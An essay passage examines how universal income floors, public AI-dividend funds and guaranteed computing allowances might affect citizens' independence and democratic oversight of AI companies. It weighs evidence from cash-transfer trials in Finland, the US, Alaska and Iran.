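Conservatives have long worried that payments make people dependent, a worry repeated in AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). For public oversight, the more serious danger is that whoever pays might use the money to keep people quiet. A government could delay payments before an election, stop paying protesters, or merely let people suspect that it might. Rulers of oil states have used payments and public services to discourage opposition.

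A floor could also reduce dependence. A worker who can pay next month's rent without her wages is freer to report a dangerous AI system, and she has more bargaining power because she can leave a bad job. Her independence still depends largely on how easily a politician can take the money away. A payment guaranteed to everyone by law and enforceable in court gives officials less power over each person than one they must approve every month. The Finnish experiment moved people partway from monthly approval toward a guaranteed payment, and if anything they voted more.

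Universal payments may also be harder to cut. BIEN argues that programs only for displaced workers would carry a stigma and have few defenders, and that officials would spend years arguing over whom AI had harmed. Freelancers whose rates have collapsed and graduates who never found a job might not qualify. Sperling replies that extending benefits to the middle class could win most of the same political support without paying everyone.

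Depending on AI companies for income would be worse than depending on a democratic government, because voters can't remove a company's directors. The organizers of the AI Dividend hope to expand it by persuading profitable AI companies to donate. BIEN likes the aim but objects to relying on the goodwill of the companies that cause the disruption. A campaign group that criticized a donor might put its members' income at risk.

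### Owning a share of AI

Shared ownership is meant to solve this problem by making people's share of AI's profits a right instead of a gift. Universal basic capital would give everyone assets, such as shares in a fund. BIEN proposes a public fund that would receive shares in AI companies, or rights to buy them later, when those companies accept subsidies, government contracts or other public help. Companies would also pay fees for the scarce electricity, land and water they use. The fund would invest around the world and pay everyone a cash dividend.

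BIEN justifies the dividend on the grounds that AI companies rely on public research, public infrastructure and human culture. On this view, people who receive the dividend have already contributed, which partly answers Autor. They may not all feel like contributors, though. A translator who lost her job might reasonably say that her old translations helped train the model that replaced her, but many people would have no such obvious connection.

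Shared ownership could also weaken public oversight by giving citizens a financial reason to oppose rules on AI companies. Suppose each adult receives $3,000 a year from a fund that owns only AI companies, and a proposed safety law would reduce those companies' profits by 10%. If dividends fell in proportion, the law would cost each adult $300 a year, or $45 if AI companies made up only 15% of the fund. A fund that invests widely, as BIEN suggests, would give people less financial reason to oppose strict rules, but they would also gain less if AI companies grew much faster than the rest of the economy.

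Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control, because some shares pay dividends but carry no votes. A public fund with enough voting shares could press an AI company for information or help remove its directors, but the fund's managers would decide how to vote. BIEN wants professional managers protected from political interference, which makes it harder for politicians to raid the fund but also for citizens to direct it.

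Some writers propose guaranteeing people an allowance of computing power and capable AI tools. They worry that people could have a comfortable income and still be unable to do anything important without a big company's permission. The allowance could also help with oversight, since a neighborhood group could use it to analyze a planning application for a data center or search thousands of pages of company disclosures for contradictions.

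But the group would be relying on a company's AI to investigate the industry that made it, and being allowed to use a model doesn't mean being allowed to inspect it. Citizens would still need disclosure laws, independent inspectors and courts. Access to AI would make those institutions easier to use, as would income or shares if they gave people time, but none of these could replace the institutions.

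### What no trial has tested

No experiment has tested a permanent, universal income floor during mass job loss. Existing programs have some of its features.

| Program | How long it lasts | Who receives it | Amount per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US experiment | Three years | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $12,000 |
| Finnish experiment | Two years | 2,000 unemployed people | €6,720 |
| Cherokee casino payments | No fixed end | Members of the tribe | About $4,000 for each adult when studied |
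| Alaska dividend | No fixed end | Nearly all residents | $1,606 in 2019 |

Iran came closer to a large universal payment with a 2011 policy that gave more than 70 million people the equivalent of 28% of the median household income per head. Researchers found no effect on the share of people in the labor force. This is useful evidence about work, but it isn't a good guide to democratic oversight because Iran's elections are too restricted.

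How long the payments last could matter a great deal. American recipients knew their money would stop after three years, so paying off debts or buying a car made more sense than rebuilding their lives around politics. Someone with a lifelong guarantee might leave a bad job, train as a lawyer or spend years on a campaign, but might also take the money for granted.

Trials that pick individuals at random also can't measure the effects of paying everyone. If one tenant in a building receives $1,000 a month, the landlord has little reason to raise the rent, but he may if every tenant receives it. Payments to 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas were not a campaign issue in 2022, but a universal floor would affect every voter, and parties would compete over its size and who should pay for it.

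Mass job loss would make those elections even more important. Most people in the trials could hope to increase their income by finding a job or getting a raise, but people with no prospect of work could do so mainly by voting for a higher floor. They might turn out in large numbers, as retirees do to defend their pensions. That would keep them engaged in politics, but most of their effort could go toward the size of the payment and very little toward how companies and governments use AI.
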